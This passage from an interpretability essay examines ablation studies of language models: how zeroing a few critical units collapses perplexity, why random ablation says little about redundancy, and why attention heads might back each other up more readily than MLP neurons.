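The rise in perplexity of up to 20 orders of magnitude occurred in Gemma-7B, not in a 72-billion-parameter model as the study's abstract states. Zeroing up to 1,000 random units in three models of about 70 billion parameters raised perplexity only gradually.

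These units are probably not hidden MLP neurons. Qin and colleagues count more than 1.1 billion units in Qwen2.5-72B, which has about 2.4 million hidden MLP neurons, and they place most of the critical units in the down-projection. The units may be coordinates of the layer's output, in which case each would combine contributions from all of the layer's neurons.

Another of their tests comes closer to ablating hidden neurons. They zeroed units in the gate and up projections, whose outputs are multiplied together in a gated MLP, so zeroing either one makes the neuron's activation zero. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the ten highest-ranked units raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6, and zeroing 1,000 raised it to 307. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing ten units raised perplexity only from 13.5 to 16.5, but zeroing 1,000 raised it to 498. Zeroing a small fraction of the neurons therefore did serious damage,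 though far less than the collapse shown in the table.

### Why random damage says little about backups

A model's tolerance of random damage doesn't show that its important groups have backups, because random damage almost never hits those groups. Qin and colleagues count about 1.1 billion units in Llama-3.3-70B and identify seven as critical. A random sample of 1,000 units would include one of the seven about six times in a million, and they averaged over ten random samples.

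Tests that remove random neurons can also miss small groups with a specific function. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so a random set of 1,000 would include at least one of the six "an" neurons only 1.3% of the time, and losing just one would barely matter. Even removing all six might not affect the model's predictions on text that doesn't contain "an".

Random removal is a harsher test for heads than for neurons because there are far fewer heads. A random tenth of GPT-2 small's heads (14 out of 144) has a 27% chance of including at least one of the three name movers. In Gong and colleagues' pruning test, removing a random tenth of heads raised perplexity from 47.9 to 78. Comparing random heads with random neurons would therefore mostly reflect how many of each there are and how unevenly importance is spread among them.

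Qin and colleagues did find redundancy among the critical units. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing any one of the four raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and zeroing any three raised it to between 22.7 and 24.9. Zeroing all four raised it to 1.6 million. The increases in loss from zeroing each unit separately add up to 0.09 nats, compared with an increase of 11.4 nats from zeroing all four together.

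The search stopped as soon as perplexity had risen tenfold on the search text, so the three highest-ranked units could not have caused such a rise there. This explains part of the pattern, but not why the other sets of three did so little damage. Saturation of the output probabilities probably doesn't explain that either, because the intact model was already uncertain about many tokens. There could still be a threshold earlier in the model, for example in a normalisation step.

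By the earlier definition, each of the four units is a backup for the other three, but nothing outside the set can replace all four. Qin and colleagues suggest that the remaining units partly compensate for the missing ones. They do not report whether the remaining units' activations changed, so the result is consistent with both parallel redundancy and recruitment.

### What a head can do that a neuron can't

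The architecture offers some reasons to expect heads to take over more easily than neurons. These are arguments from how the components work, and no experiment has tested them directly. At position $t$, a head adds

$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, x_s W_V W_O$$

to the residual stream. Here $x_s$ is the normalised stream vector at position $s$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output weights, and $A_{ts}$ is the attention that position $t$ gives to position $s$. A neuron adds $h_j w_j$, in which only the number $h_j$ can change.

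A head can write something new by attending to a different word. The backup name movers seem to have done this, since their direct contribution to the right name grew far more than their output did. A single neuron can only scale what it writes, so if its activation grows by 15%, its direct contribution does too, as long as the normalisation divisor stays fixed.

The same flexibility lets one head cover many cases. A name mover can copy almost any name in the text, whereas a neuron's output vector promotes the same tokens every time. Attention weights also add up to 1, so if removing a primary group reduces a later head's attention to one word, its attention to others must increase, although those words may not be useful.

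Groups of neurons are less limited than single neurons because their combined effect also depends on how activity is divided among them. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the margin per unit of activation and another subtracts 1. With activations of 5 and 4, they contribute 1 in total. If the activations change to 6 and 3, they contribute 3, although their total activity is still 9. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small also has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so different sets of neurons may be able to write nearly the same vector. One set could back up another only if its input weights produced the right activations when the other was missing.

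Neurons also can't fetch information from other positions. If the removed heads were the only ones bringing "Mary" to the end of the prompt, no MLP neuron there could recover the name. But choosing words to follow "an" mostly requires information already at that position, so other neurons could in principle take over. A function's redundancy may therefore depend more on whether it moves information or transforms it in place than on whether heads or neurons normally perform it.

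The Hydra effect provides limited evidence that attention heads and neuron groups respond differently to ablation. A later attention layer contributed more to the answer, while late MLP layers mainly erased less of it. But these measurements covered whole layers, not heads or neuron groups.
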